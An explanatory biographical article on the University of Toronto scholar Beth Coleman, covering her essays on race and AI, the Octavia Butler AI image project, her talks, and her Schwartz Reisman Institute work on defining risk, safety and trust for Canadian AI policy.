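# Beth Coleman at the Schwartz Reisman Institute and her public talks on AI and society

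## Beth Coleman and the Schwartz Reisman Institute

Beth Coleman is a professor of data and cities at the University of Toronto who studies how digital technology, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), relates to race, city life and art. She teaches at the Institute of Communication, Culture, Information and Technology on the Mississauga campus and has a graduate appointment at the Faculty of Information. Since September 2023 she has also been a research lead at the university's interdisciplinary Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), which is unrelated to SRI International, the California research company. Much of her work at SRI concerns trust. She convened a first group of researchers on the subject in 2024, and since September 2025 she has led a larger international one, the AI & Trust Working Group.

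Coleman came to AI from media studies and the arts. She earned a doctorate from New York University in 2004 and held posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Waterloo before moving to Toronto. According to *Octavia Butler AI*, the University of Michigan Digital Studies Institute's announcement of one of her talks, she also co-founded SoundLab Cultural Alchemy, an art and sound platform, and has exhibited at the Whitney Museum in New York and the Musée d'Art moderne in Paris. This background explains why some of her arguments about AI take the form of images and exhibitions.

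### Race, avatars and the limits of AI

The essay "Race as Technology" appeared in 2009 in a special issue of the film and media journal *Camera Obscura*. In *Introduction*, the essay that opened the issue, Chun (2009) asked whether race might be "a technique that one uses, even as one is used by it". In answer, Coleman asks readers to think of race as a technology, in the broad sense of an external device that helps people find their way through the world, rather than as a biological or genetic trait. When race is treated as a trait, a person simply has it, and others claim to infer that person's abilities and prospects from it. Coleman's view leaves more room for agency, because a device is made by people, for purposes that historians can name, and other people can use it for purposes of their own. Coleman does not deny that race has served as an instrument of hierarchy, but proposes that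 it can be used differently.

People seldom choose the race that others assign them, and a driver whom the police have pulled over cannot set it aside, which is an obvious difficulty for treating race as a device. Chun allows for this by describing race as a technique that also uses the person. The essay is therefore more persuasive about what race does than about how freely anyone can use it. If race is already a technique for sorting people, then an AI system that sorts loan applicants or job candidates is a similar device, and prejudice in its results is less surprising than engineers sometimes think.

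Two years later, Coleman published *Hello Avatar: Rise of the Networked Generation* (MIT Press, 2011), a book about the figures that represent people online. She argues that people live on a continuum between the virtual and the real, not in two separate worlds, and that they act along it through their avatars. She coined the term "x-reality" for this continuum. As in the essay, Coleman explores agency by taking something that seems to represent a person and asking what the person can do with it.

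Coleman's later fellowship project at Toronto, "Thinking the Limits: AI Unbound", applied the question directly to AI. In the project summary on the University of Toronto's page *Beth Coleman*, she observes that every call for an ethical, unbiased or fair AI implies a limit on what AI may do. She accepts that there should be no military "killer robot" and that algorithmic sorting should not reproduce a racist logic, but she wants research to move past correction and ask what AI could generate. She also concedes that current machine learning is a black box, so it is hard to trace how a system arrived at its output. This makes her project harder, because it is as difficult to tell whether an opaque system has done something liberating as whether it has done harm. Coleman took the idea further in talks and artwork based on Octavia Butler's science fiction, where she argued for making AI "more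 wild".

### University posts and ties to Google

Coleman has run two other bodies at Toronto. From 2021 to 2023 she was founding director of the Black Research Network, a university initiative that supports the work of Black scholars. According to *Professor Beth Coleman named KMDI Director*, a notice from the Knowledge Media Design Institute (KMDI), the job involved managing a staff of four and a budget of almost a million dollars, and writing the network's first strategic plan. The notice also announced Coleman's appointment as director of KMDI for a two-year term from July 1, 2024. Ron Baecker founded KMDI in 1996 to study and design the media through which people learn and collaborate, and it draws on more than twenty-five departments. The announced term ended in mid-2026, but KMDI's *About Us* page still lists Coleman as director.

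She also directs the City as Platform lab, and in 2023 she and a co-author wrote about how the City of Toronto governs and shares data. Her announced books show how her interests have shifted. The fellowship page lists a work in progress on "the networked city", while her more recent University of Toronto Mississauga profile, *Beth Coleman*, lists *AI in the World: Perils and Possibilities of a General Purpose Technology* instead.

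Coleman has two ties to Google, and her biographies disagree about the dates of both. One is an award from Artists + Machine Intelligence, a Google programme that funds creative uses of AI and cultural research about it. Nearly every biography dates the award to 2021, but Google's *Historical AMI Research Awardees* and an earlier edition of that list both put it under 2020. A simple error by Google seems unlikely, since both lists have a different University of Toronto researcher under 2021. The award is best dated to 2020. Perhaps the biographies count from when the work began.

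The other tie is a post as senior visiting researcher with Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups, and with its Responsible AI team. Here the record is messier:

| Where the post appears | How it is dated |
|---|---|
| Digital Studies Institute, talk announcement | 2022 |
| Black Research Network, news item of May 2023 | Current at that time |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2025 seminar announcement | Still current |
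| Schwartz Reisman Institute, working group page | 2023–24 |

The Black Research Network's news item, *BRN Director Beth Coleman shares thoughts on inclusivity and AI* (2023), is the strongest of these sources because it is dated. It shows that Coleman held the post by May 2023, before the 2023–24 academic year began. A Brain post starting later that year is also improbable, because Google had merged Brain into Google DeepMind in April. Most likely, the post began in 2022 or early 2023 and ended in 2024, and the 2025 announcement reused an old biography. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group* page now describes the post as a past one.

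Coleman was working with Google staff by the end of 2022. In the position paper *Redefining Relationships in Music*, Coleman, Diaz and colleagues (2022) argued that AI tools would reshape musical culture, helping some musicians, listeners and companies and harming others. Coleman listed the University of Toronto as her affiliation, and her co-authors listed Google. The paper is frank about risks but does not recommend particular actions. None of this shows that Google steered her views, and she routinely discloses the connection. The connection is still relevant to work on whether the public should trust AI developers, since Google is one of the largest.

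### The institute

Two Canadian entrepreneurs, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, made the institute possible in 2019 with a $100 million gift, which the University of Toronto described as the largest donation in its history. The gift also went towards a 750,000-square-foot complex for AI scientists, biomedical researchers and start-up companies.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) states the institute's mission as deepening knowledge of technologies, societies and what it means to be human, and building solutions from that knowledge. The plan argues that the law requires too little of AI, since car makers must fit seatbelts but nobody has to build fairness into an algorithm. It also argues that the law gets in the way of good uses. For instance, data rules that predate digital medical records make it slow to pool health data that could improve treatment.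 The institute's founders blamed both problems on a legal system built for twentieth-century manufacturing. They considered abstract ethical principles a weak remedy and wanted new kinds of regulation, including private auditors and certifiers under democratic oversight.

Such a programme needs people from several disciplines. The first research leads came from computer science, engineering, law, philosophy, biology and political science, and they met regularly for several months to explain their jargon to one another. A Council of Deans appointed by the university's president approves the strategy and budget. Gillian Hadfield was the founding director. Kelly Lyons became interim director in January 2024, and David Lie is now the director.

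The gift agreement set targets of fifty papers and one book a year from affiliated scholars within three years, with at least ten publications a year pairing a scientist with someone from the social sciences or humanities. The scholars were also to bring in $1 million a year in outside funding by the third year and $2 million a year by the tenth. These targets measure activity, and an institute can meet them without changing anything beyond the university. The plan added a harder test, which counts how many governance mechanisms inspired by the institute are adopted or piloted by governments, companies or civil society groups. That test is also a fair standard for Coleman's policy work.

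Under the plan, the institute was expected to widen its scope to biotechnology after five years, but it has not obviously done so. All eight research leads for 2025–26 announced projects on AI, and in *Ensure AI serves the public good*, the University of Toronto now presents the institute to donors as a home for experts in AI safety.

The institute's most regular public event is a weekly seminar, which the founders meant to be accessible to people from any discipline. A speaker talks for 45 minutes, and an open discussion follows. People who register receive a Zoom link, and the institute posts a recording online. Coleman gave one of these seminars, *Building trust in AI*, in 2025 (Schwartz Reisman Institute), and Shion Guha moderated. The format suits speakers who want to test an argument on both computer scientists and lawyers, and the recording makes the idea public before the paper is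 published.

### The 2023 appointment

In early September 2023, the Schwartz Reisman Institute announced in *SRI leadership team welcomes Beth Coleman, Kelly Lyons, and Anna Su* that three Toronto professors were joining its research leadership. Coleman, then an associate professor, and Su, a legal scholar who works on human rights and technology, became research leads. Lyons, a specialist in how people interact with computers, became one of three associate directors, who also serve as research leads. Coleman had already been a faculty affiliate of the institute and had founded its Trusted Data Sharing group with Lie and the law professor Lisa Austin.

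A research lead helps choose the institute's research directions and events, runs interdisciplinary projects, mentors younger researchers, and presents results in a form that policymakers, companies and the public can use. As convenors, research leads influence what the institute studies, but the Council of Deans controls the money, and no government has to take their advice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects* lists the 2025–26 group as three computer scientists, a psychologist, a literary scholar, a lawyer, a philosopher of science and Coleman, whose role the institute had renewed.

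The institute describes Coleman as research lead on "AI policy and praxis", where praxis means practice informed by theory. The Mississauga profile uses both that name and "AI & Society" for her area. The first suggests advising on rules and the second studying culture at large, and Coleman does some of both. In 2023 she planned projects that fit either label, on collaboration between people and machine learning systems, inclusive language in large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and trust between people and machines. Trust has since become her main work at the institute.

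### Terms for machines and terms for trust

Coleman often aims her criticism of AI at supervised learning, which means training a model on examples that people have labelled. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay might collect old loan files and mark each one "repaid" or "defaulted". The model predicts the label for each file, and a training procedure adjusts the model to reduce its errors. After many rounds, the bank applies it to new applicants. The method works well when the future resembles the files, but the model also reproduces any faults in them. If the bank had instead used its loan officers' past approvals as labels, and the officers had turned away Black applicants who would have repaid, the model would learn to do the same and would be scored as accurate for doing so.

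Generative AI refers to models that produce new text, images or sound from patterns in their training data. The term describes a kind of output, so it isn't the opposite of supervised learning, which is a way of training, although some of Coleman's language about prediction and generation can give that impression. A chatbot's model typically learns first by predicting the next word in vast amounts of unlabelled text, and then from examples that people have written or rated. Generative models also learn from the past, and Coleman explores in art projects whether they can do more than rearrange it.

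An example from outside computing shows how reliance, trust and trustworthiness differ. A driver lives in a town with one garage, and the next mechanic is two hours away. When the brakes squeal, the driver has them repaired at the local garage and drives home on them, while doubting every line of the invoice. This is reliance, which means acting on what someone or something delivers, and it doesn't require trust. Trust is a willingness to depend on the mechanic when the mechanic could let the driver down, such as by accepting that the brakes are safe without wanting a second opinion. Skill and honesty make a mechanic trustworthy whether or not anyone in town trusts them, so people may distrust a good mechanic or trust a bad one who is charming.

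Reliance, trust and trustworthiness can also occur separately with AI. A caseworker whose employer requires a computer-generated risk score relies on it, perhaps resentfully, whether or not they trust it. The number of people who use a system is therefore weak evidence of trust, and surveys of trust are weak evidence of whether the system deserves it. Establishing that requires testing the system and examining the organisation that runs it.

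Philosophers also disagree about whether it is possible to trust a machine at all. Annette Baier argued in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) that trust, unlike mere reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal. A driver relies on a brake pad, for example, but is not betrayed by it when it fails. On a strict reading of Baier, "trusting AI" means trusting the people who build and deploy it. Coleman applies the word to systems as well as to the people and institutions behind them, and so has to explain how the two kinds of trust are related.

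## Talks and art on speculative fiction and AI, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, Coleman made one argument about AI in a journal article, a series of computer-generated images, a book and talks. She argues that AI should become "more wild", meaning better at generating new possibilities and less tied to repeating its training data. The article came first and contains most of the reasoning.

### From labelled dogs to wild AI

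In *Technology of the Surround*, Coleman (2021) begins with the common demand that AI developers be transparent and accountable. She shares the worry behind it, since AI systems keep reproducing harmful bias, but she doubts that correcting these systems will create fairer opportunities.

She starts with supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples, and borrows a case from the neural network pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A system has to tell Samoyeds, which are large white dogs, from white wolves. After training, it scores each new picture, and a score above some threshold counts as "dog". The system has no information about how dogs and wolves live, and it succeeds when its label matches the one the labellers would have chosen.

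Companies use the same procedure to decide who gets a loan, an advertisement or a job interview. As with the bank's old loan files, past discrimination carries over into the predictions, even if nobody intends it. Coleman gives the minor example of face data that researchers gathered from free online pictures in the 2000s. George W. Bush appeared in far too many of the pictures, and the white North American man became the standard face.

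Coleman argues that skewed results are symptoms of a design whose purpose is to sort and rank, so more diverse data or more transparent algorithms mostly patch problems after the fact. She cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found in 2018 that commercial systems for guessing gender from a photograph made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. This example also counts against her argument, because a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies named in the first test had cut those errors sharply. Lower error rates don't settle whether anyone should be guessing the gender of strangers at all, which is the kind of question Coleman thinks ethics should put first.

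Her alternative is unsupervised learning, in which a system receives data without labels and looks for structure in it. Given thousands of photographs, it might group them by outline, colour or some feature that no person would have chosen. Coleman's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that learned the board game Go without records of human games. It began with random moves, played against itself for three days and developed strategies outside the human tradition. She would like people to treat AI as a partner that works things out differently, not as an extension of themselves.

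AlphaGo Zero is an awkward model for social life. Computer scientists usually class its method, reinforcement learning, separately from unsupervised learning because the program gets a clear signal of whether it won or lost. Coleman grants that people supplied the rules and the goal. The program therefore had to work out only how to win, whereas a fair housing policy has no comparably clear measure of success.

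A system can also rediscover old categories without labels. An algorithm that groups the residents of a segregated city by address, income and school will recover the segregation even if its data never mention race. Coleman cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks in 2016, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and concedes that such systems learn racism and sexism from the internet "in record time". She answers that a model trained on Frantz Fanon and other anti-colonial writers might speak a different language. It might, but this changes the training data, a remedy she had called inadequate for supervised systems. The type of learning seems to matter less than she suggests, and the choice of material and purpose matters more.

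### What "surround" means

Coleman takes the word "surround" from Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, two theorists in Black studies. Their book *The Undercommons* (2013) uses a fort as its central image of settler colonialism. The surround is the space outside the fort that the fort does not govern. Coleman connects this space with the maroons, people who escaped slavery and hid in the swamps and forests of the Americas. She calls the tradition that descends from them "black techné". It joins art and politics, repurposes the signs of power, and keeps moving. Her earlier idea of race as a technology is part of this tradition.

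When Coleman applies the word to AI, it gains a second, more literal meaning. Sensors and data systems surround people in large cities and exchange information that no person sees. Nobody can say exactly where such a technology ends, or govern all of it. Coleman sees this as both a danger and an opportunity, because a technology that nobody fully controls might stop serving the old ranking of human lives. She uses the term "colonial sublime" for the way colonial thinking makes that ranking look natural.

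Coleman draws on two other theorists to make the case. Luciana Parisi, a philosopher of technology, describes AI as an alien intelligence that is no longer just a tool. Karen Barad, a feminist theorist of science, argues from quantum physics that things have no fixed boundaries before they interact. Light behaves as a wave or as particles depending on the apparatus, and Coleman asks why social categories should be any more fixed. The analogy is suggestive, but the behaviour of light is not evidence about categories in a loan database.

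Coleman herself raises a more serious difficulty. Slavery equated people with machines, and the maroons fled from exactly that, so it is strange to cast a machine as the new maroon. She accepts the point but makes the comparison anyway. It matters, though, who is escaping from whom. A maroon who escaped a planter gained freedom, but tenants gain none when the software that screens them escapes everyone's control, and they may lose the official they could have complained to.

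### Butler's aliens

Speculative fiction is set in worlds that differ from ours, and it gave Coleman a way to picture an intelligence that is neither human nor a tool. She chose the Xenogenesis trilogy by Octavia Butler, a Black American science fiction writer. In the novels, a nuclear war has left Earth uninhabitable, and an alien species, the Oankali, has rescued the few survivors. Lilith Iyapo, a Black woman, wakes aboard their living ship 250 years later. The Oankali can read and alter genes. They make Earth habitable again and in return insist on interbreeding with humans, whom they consider doomed because they are both intelligent and hierarchical. Humans who refuse may live apart, but the Oankali have made them infertile. Lilith's part-alien son eventually persuades the Oankali to let these people have children of their own, on Mars.

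Several University of Toronto pages about Coleman's project refer to Butler's "1980 Xenogenesis trilogy". The date is wrong, perhaps because someone dropped the "s" from "1980s". *Dawn* came out in 1987, and HiLobrow's *Best 1987 Adventures (6)* (2020) lists *Adulthood Rites* under 1988 and *Imago* under 1989. Butler also said she began the books in despair at Ronald Reagan's talk of winnable nuclear wars during his first term, which started in 1981.

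Coleman explained her choice in an interview for the Black Research Network's *Octavia Butler, aliens and more* (2023). She had wondered whether there was room for "a wild intelligence" unlike our own, which led her to ask what it would mean to engage meaningfully with aliens. The Oankali fit this question well because the humans in the novels both need and dread them.

The novels also fit the opposite argument. The Oankali are expert classifiers who inspect a species, find it defective and decide who may reproduce. HiLobrow describes their rule as imperialism and observes that Lilith lacks agency under it. A reader could easily finish the trilogy more afraid of a well-meaning superior intelligence.

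### The images, the exhibition and the book

For the project Octavia Butler AI (OBAI), Coleman gathered Afrofuturist pictures, which imagine Black futures through technology and science fiction, from the internet. She used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), according to The Varsity (2023), a University of Toronto student newspaper. GANs, which Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2014, consist of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates which images in a mixture of training pictures and generated ones are real. Training doesn't require labels describing the pictures. It improves both the discriminator's accuracy and the generator's ability to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, until the generated images closely resemble the training pictures.

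*Reality was Whatever Happened* (2023), an announcement by the Jackman Humanities Institute, which supported the project, describes the method as a way to "escape the regime of classification". This is only partly true. A GAN does not need people to sort its pictures by race or gender, but its discriminator is itself a classifier, which separates "real" from "generated" much as the earlier system separated "dog" from "not dog". The discriminator also pushes the generator to produce pictures like those in the training set. In an example from The Varsity, a model trained on 100 pictures of Earth, 80 of them showing a square planet, will mostly produce square planets. Anything unconventional in OBAI therefore probably comes more from Coleman's choice of pictures and what she did with the results than from the absence of labels.

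The project produced three series. The Alice images merge a Black feminine figure with non-human forms in soft lines that resemble oil painting, and Coleman later made oil paintings to go with them. The Oceanic images come from the same model but use sea creatures and vivid colours. For the third series, BPP, Coleman created a model that fills landscapes with crowds and historical figures, inspired by the Black Panther Party. The university's descriptions do not give the number of training pictures, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far the images depart from their sources.

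The exhibition, *Reality was Whatever Happened: Octavia Butler AI and Other Possible Worlds*, ran from November 2 to 4, 2023 at the University of Toronto's Centre for Culture and Technology. Google's art programme, the Canada Council for the Arts and the Jackman Humanities Institute supported it. The university's Faculty of Information advertised a symposium for the afternoon of November 3. According to The Varsity, the opening on November 2 included two public conversations. In the first, Alessandra Renzi of Concordia University asked Coleman what could be done to prevent racial bias in AI. In the second, the technoscience scholar Michelle Murphy compared AI to Butler's aliens and suggested that people might work both with it and against it. The exhibition later travelled to Germany and other countries, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Octavia Butler, aliens and more*.

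K. Verlag in Berlin published the accompanying book, Coleman's *Reality Was Whatever Happened*, on October 1, a month before the opening. The title comes from *Dawn*, in which the captive Lilith settles on this definition of reality because she cannot check what she perceives. Contributors to the 132-page book include Murphy, the artist and musician JJJJJerome Ellis, the architect Mitch McEwen and Lee Smolin, a physicist who works on quantum gravity. Their subjects include Black computing, Indigenous AI and digital repetition. Coleman also talks with the philosopher Etienne Turpin, K. Verlag's general editor, about how artists work with AI.

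### Talks in Michigan, New York and Copenhagen

Coleman presented the project at the University of Michigan as "Octavia Butler AI: Other Radical Possibilities of Technology". The Digital Studies Institute hosted the talk, in person and online, as the second lecture in the Search Engines series. It probably took place in 2023, since the University of Michigan's *Astria Suparak* (2023) dates another talk from the series' first season to November 15 of that year. Coleman's abstract repeats the opening of the 2021 article almost word for word, but adds the "alien encounters" in Butler's novels as a second starting point. She spoke with Lisa Nakamura, the institute's founding director, who has written on race and gender online since 1994, and André Brock of Georgia Tech, who wrote a book on African American digital culture. Both suited the subject because they study what people do with technologies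 that others designed.

On April 10, 2024, Coleman joined a panel in New York with the film director Bennett Miller and the artists Mimi Ọnụọha and David Salle. The Whitney Museum's *Hand In Hand* (2024) lists new forms of creativity and the corporate structures behind AI among the panel's topics. The second topic was pertinent to Coleman because Google had supported her own images.

Coleman presented the 2021 article to an audience of anthropologists in her keynote "Technological Surround as the Digital Everyday: AI in the World". She gave it at a two-day conference held jointly by two research projects led by Karen Waltorp at the University of Copenhagen. One project ended in 2024 and the other began that year, which supports the 2024 date. The conference dealt with digital life and energy in Cape Town, especially on the Cape Flats at the city's edge. In the University of Copenhagen's *Technological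 Surround as the Digital Everyday*, the organisers define surrounds as urban spaces "beyond control and capture" where rebellion and invention take place. They take from Coleman the idea that people can turn oppressive digital technologies towards liberation, and ask what it means in South Africa after apartheid.

The title of the keynote suggests a change of emphasis, from AI as an alien to AI as part of ordinary life. Cape Town is also a good place to test the idea. The 2021 article assumes that computing is everywhere, as it more or less is in a wealthy city full of sensors. On the Cape Flats, power cuts regularly interrupt digital services, so the technology surrounds people only some of the time, and losing it does little to liberate them.

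### When AI decides about people

Unpredictability is welcome in a picture, but it is a fault in a system that decides who gets a mortgage, a hospital bed or parole. People facing these decisions need to know the rule, see that it treats similar cases alike, and be able to appeal, which is impossible if the system forms its own categories and produces surprising results. An applicant turned down by a biased model can at least show a pattern, which might not exist if the model is wild. Romi Morrison of the University of California, Los Angeles touched on the problem at the Toronto event. According to The Varsity, Morrison said that our inability to predict what AI will produce strains the relationship between people and machines, and that the risk of AI learning white supremacy strains it further.

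The 2021 article contains a partial reply. Coleman accepts that clear categories are useful, for instance when a system has to find pneumonia quickly and accurately in a lung X-ray, and says that AI in the wild is no panacea. She writes that "the need to audit persists", particularly for supervised learning, and that developers must still document their data sets, because the conditions for trusting AI enough to experiment freely do not exist and perhaps never will. Even with unsupervised learning, she expects people to choose the inputs and decide which of the system's suggestions to follow.

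On this reading, wild AI is used to generate proposals, and people make the decisions. This division of labour is reasonable and meets the objection, but it weakens the larger claim, because the mortgage applicant still faces an ordinary predictive model and is protected only by the auditing and correction that Coleman set out to move beyond. Her remarks in 2023 were more practical. In comments to *Teen Vogue* that the Black Research Network reprinted, she said that the training of most models lacked diversity, and she described having a diverse team from the start of a project as established good practice. This is good advice, but it is corrective, so it fits poorly with the idea that correction is the wrong way to frame the problem.

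### Generative models since 2021

Most of today's well-known image and text generators appeared after the article and are fairly close to the kind of AI it describes. Language models learn first from unlabelled text, and image generators learn from pictures with whatever captions they had on the web. Both can produce endless variations. If labels were the main source of the trouble, these models should have had much less of it.

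In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2025), Nouar AlDahoul, Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki found marked racial and gender stereotypes in the image generator Stable Diffusion across 32 professions and eight personal attributes. The model also made people of the same race look alike, and gave nearly all Middle Eastern men beards, brown skin and traditional dress. This is an example, in a generative system, of the reproduction of the same that Coleman objected to. The study covers one family of models, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also built a tool that lets users set the mix of race and gender in the results. In their survey experiment, people who saw more inclusive faces showed less bias afterwards, so correction seems to have some value here too.

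Artists have run into the same defaults. The Center for Black Visual Culture's *How Can Synthetic Images Render Blackness?* recounts how Minne Atairu tried to make glossy Afrofuturist images with AI, in much the same genre Coleman started from, and found that the data set was biased towards white women. Bauman (2025), in *Minne Atairu on Shaping Our Own Image*, nevertheless presents Atairu's use of generative AI as activism with some potential for empowerment. Elam's view, in an essay for the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, is closer to Coleman's in 2021. She argues that more inclusive data cannot solve the basic problem, because AI still turns race into data points and so revives old ways of sorting people into types.

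Coleman's hope that AI would discover things, and not merely simulate what people know, is most convincing in areas like Go, where a result can be checked. A portrait can't be checked this way, and a commercial generator reproduces what is common in its data unless someone intervenes. With OBAI, Coleman could choose the pictures the model learned from, while most users of commercial generators can only change the prompt.

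## Defining safety and trust for AI policy, 2023 to 2025

While working on the Octavia Butler images, Coleman wrote for policymakers, who need definitions that officials can apply. Parliament was then considering a bill that would have become Canada's first general law on AI.

### Canada's unfinished AI law

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which also proposed new privacy rules. AIDA would have required companies to identify and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems before offering them to customers. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* gave software that screens people for jobs or credit as an example of such a system. Officials left the exact definition to later regulations and expected the law to take effect at least two years after the bill passed.

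Bill C-27 never passed. According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27* (2022), the official record of the bill, the government introduced it on June 16, 2022, and the House of Commons sent it to committee in April 2023. The committee discussed it at 34 meetings, the last in September 2024, but never sent it back to the House. On January 6, 2025, the Governor General prorogued Parliament at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends a session and every bill still pending, as the law firm Blakes explained in *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025).

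Evan Solomon, the AI minister in the next government, said the government would not reintroduce AIDA but might revive parts of it, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. In June 2026 the law professor Michael Geist wrote that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation and was relying on privacy and online safety law instead. He thought that postponing the hard choices would not help (Geist, 2026). That month the government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that covers chatbots. According to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would set up protocols for users in crisis. A new regulator has to work out the details that will determine what "responsibly" means, so the problem of definitions has continued after AIDA.

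### Data sharing at Toronto's city hall

Coleman's most concrete policy work of the period had little to do with AI. In early 2022, the City of Toronto invited researchers to study data issues under its new Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework. In *Policy and Practice in Data Governance and Sharing* (2023), Coleman, Mackley and colleagues examined Human Services Integration, a city project that delivers income support. They interviewed staff at the project's office and traced how data moved between city divisions and provincial agencies.

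The researchers found that municipal databases did not connect with one another and that staff struggled to verify information held in several places. For instance, if a recipient reported a new address to one office and another office kept the old one, the city had no settled way to establish which was right. The partners also had no data sharing agreement covering all of them, so they often improvised when sharing data. Mark Fox, an engineering professor and one of the researchers, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute for *The smart way to run smart cities* that divisions may even interpret the same privacy rules differently.

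Coleman and colleagues recommended access across divisions within the limits of privacy law, a procedure for finding the most accurate record, and regularly reviewed agreements on who is responsible for what. Under the framework Fox described, each party would say in advance what it will do with the data and would receive only what it needs for that purpose. Offices could then share records without depending on each other's goodwill.

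This is a sensible way to make an organisation trustworthy, but the interviews covered only city staff, who can explain what would make them willing to share a file. The people on income support, whose files these are, might have other conditions. Fox said the team would count it as a success if Toronto and other cities adopted its template. In its strategic plan, the institute also set out to measure this kind of result.

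### Risk and harm

Coleman wrote two short articles for the institute on the vocabulary of AI law with policy researchers on its staff, both apparently in the first half of 2024. The first, *The terminology of AI regulation*, written with Baldridge and Sandhu, describes "harm" as the damage that AI can cause when people rely on it, including psychological and political damage. "Risk" refers to events that might happen but have not yet, from technical failures and misuse to widespread job losses.

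They contrast the European Union's AI Act, which sets safety requirements according to risk, with AIDA, which they say classified systems by harm. They consider both concepts important but want regulators to focus mainly on risk. Regulators have often reacted only after the damage was done, and generative AI is hard to predict, so waiting for evidence of harm could mean acting too late.

AIDA and the European act differ less than they appear to. The Government of Canada called AIDA "risk-based" and said it had designed the main concepts to align with the European act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces that act's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A regulator using this definition still has to decide what counts as a harm and how severe it is. For example, probability alone isn't enough to compare the risk from a chatbot that often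 misquotes parking fines with the risk from a hospital system that very rarely misses a heart attack.

The list of harms that AIDA recognised is a better target for criticism. It covered physical or psychological harm, damage to property, and economic loss, in each case to an individual. One critic, quoted on openparliament.ca, a website that tracks Parliament, said this definition was so "siloed and individualized" that the legislation was effectively toothless. Coleman and colleagues make a similar point about finance, using the law professor Teresa Scassa's idea of "collective risks", such as market manipulation with open-source AI tools, which could destabilise a whole financial system. They understate AIDA's scope when they mention only the "individual economic harm" it covered, since it also had a separate rule against biased output. But neither the list nor that rule clearly covered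 damage to an election, which is one of the harms they say AI-curated news feeds might cause.

The article also shows how hard it is to keep the two terms distinct. Its main example of risk is an Amazon recruiting tool that favoured men over women. But the article defines a risk as something that has not yet happened, and this tool had already produced skewed results. Coleman and her co-authors add that the key to regulating risk is to anticipate people's mistaken belief in what AI can do. This applies to recruiters who think a program is impartial, but it is less helpful for systems that are dangerous because they work well, such as one that finds security holes for criminals.

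### Safety and trust

Coleman, Baldridge and Alicia Demanuele, who replaced Sandhu, wrote the second article, *The terminology of AI regulation*. They define safety as reducing or eliminating harm, a definition they take from the engineer Heidy Khlaaf. Aviation is their model of technical safety because regulators set rules for the aircraft, the crew and the flight, and the industry has tested those rules over decades. But they note that full-body airport scanners, introduced in the 2000s to make flying safer, exposed passengers' bodies to strangers, and that security staff used intrusive searches disproportionately on minority groups. A passenger can therefore be safe by the technical standard and still feel unsafe. Coleman and her co-authors call the feeling of safety "psychosocial" safety and ask policymakers to attend to both kinds.

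The three observe that "AI safety" has no agreed meaning, although governments have embraced the term. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it for dangers ranging from breaches of intellectual property to biological and nuclear threats. Such a broad term can unite people from many fields behind a policy, but engineers can't tell from it what to test.

For trust, they borrow a definition that the engineering researchers John D. Lee and Katrina See published in 2004. It describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable, much as a driver depends on a mechanic who could let them down. Reliability, accountability and transparency usually affect trust, but their importance varies with the setting. A patient may care who is liable for an injury when an AI system helps decide their treatment,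 but liability rarely comes up when software recommends a song.

The most original part of the article concerns chatbots, which reply in fluent sentences, much as a person would, whereas a search engine returns a ranked list of sources. Coleman and colleagues suggest that, because the exchange resembles a conversation, people's readiness to assume the answer is accurate can "perhaps be described as trust", and not merely as a judgement of statistical reliability.

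This is plausible as psychology but an awkward basis for a policy of building trust. Fluency makes a wrong answer as persuasive as a right one, so the resemblance to conversation may be a reason to make people more wary. In a paper subtitled "Designing for Appropriate Reliance", Lee and See argued that trust should match what a system can do, so on their view a regulator should sometimes want trust to fall.

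The article advises governments to find out how different groups of users understand trust, and to bring researchers together to agree on a common vocabulary. It also presents "trust-building regulation" as a way to avoid choosing between preventing harm and encouraging innovation, because such regulation would bring human values into how people assess and adopt AI. The article does not describe a rule that would do this. A duty to report incidents and an advertising campaign might both build trust, but only the reporting duty would give people a better reason to trust AI.

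### The first trust group and Rachel Katz's objection

Coleman had already started work on a common vocabulary. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI working group will explore the role of trust*, she invited doctoral and postdoctoral researchers to join a group that would survey how different disciplines define and apply trust in machine learning. Applications closed on January 22, 2024, and the group was to meet monthly until May. Its white paper was due by the end of that summer but did not come out until 2026.

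The group had ten members, including Coleman and Demanuele. The others came from computer science, engineering, psychology, criminology, health policy, information studies, the history and philosophy of science, and literary studies. Members explained why they joined in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI working group investigating the concept of trust from across disciplinary perspectives*, and they differed over whether there is any trust in AI to study. Davide Gentile, an engineer, runs simulations of people making high-risk decisions with the help of a machine learning system. He thinks trust matters because it may predict when people will rely on such systems. Rachel Katz, a philosopher who studies therapy apps with no human clinician, said, "I actually don't believe it's possible for humans to trust AI."

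Therapy suggests a strong reason for Katz's position, though she did not give her reasons there. A patient who confides in a therapist depends on the therapist's care and professional duty, and can feel betrayed if the therapist gossips. An app has no duty to anyone. If it gives terrible advice, the patient is harmed but, on Annette Baier's account of trust, not betrayed. Leo Huang, a psychologist in the group, was more hopeful. Huang studies whether AI can offer emotional support when friends and family fall short, and wanted to know how people might have useful relationships with it.

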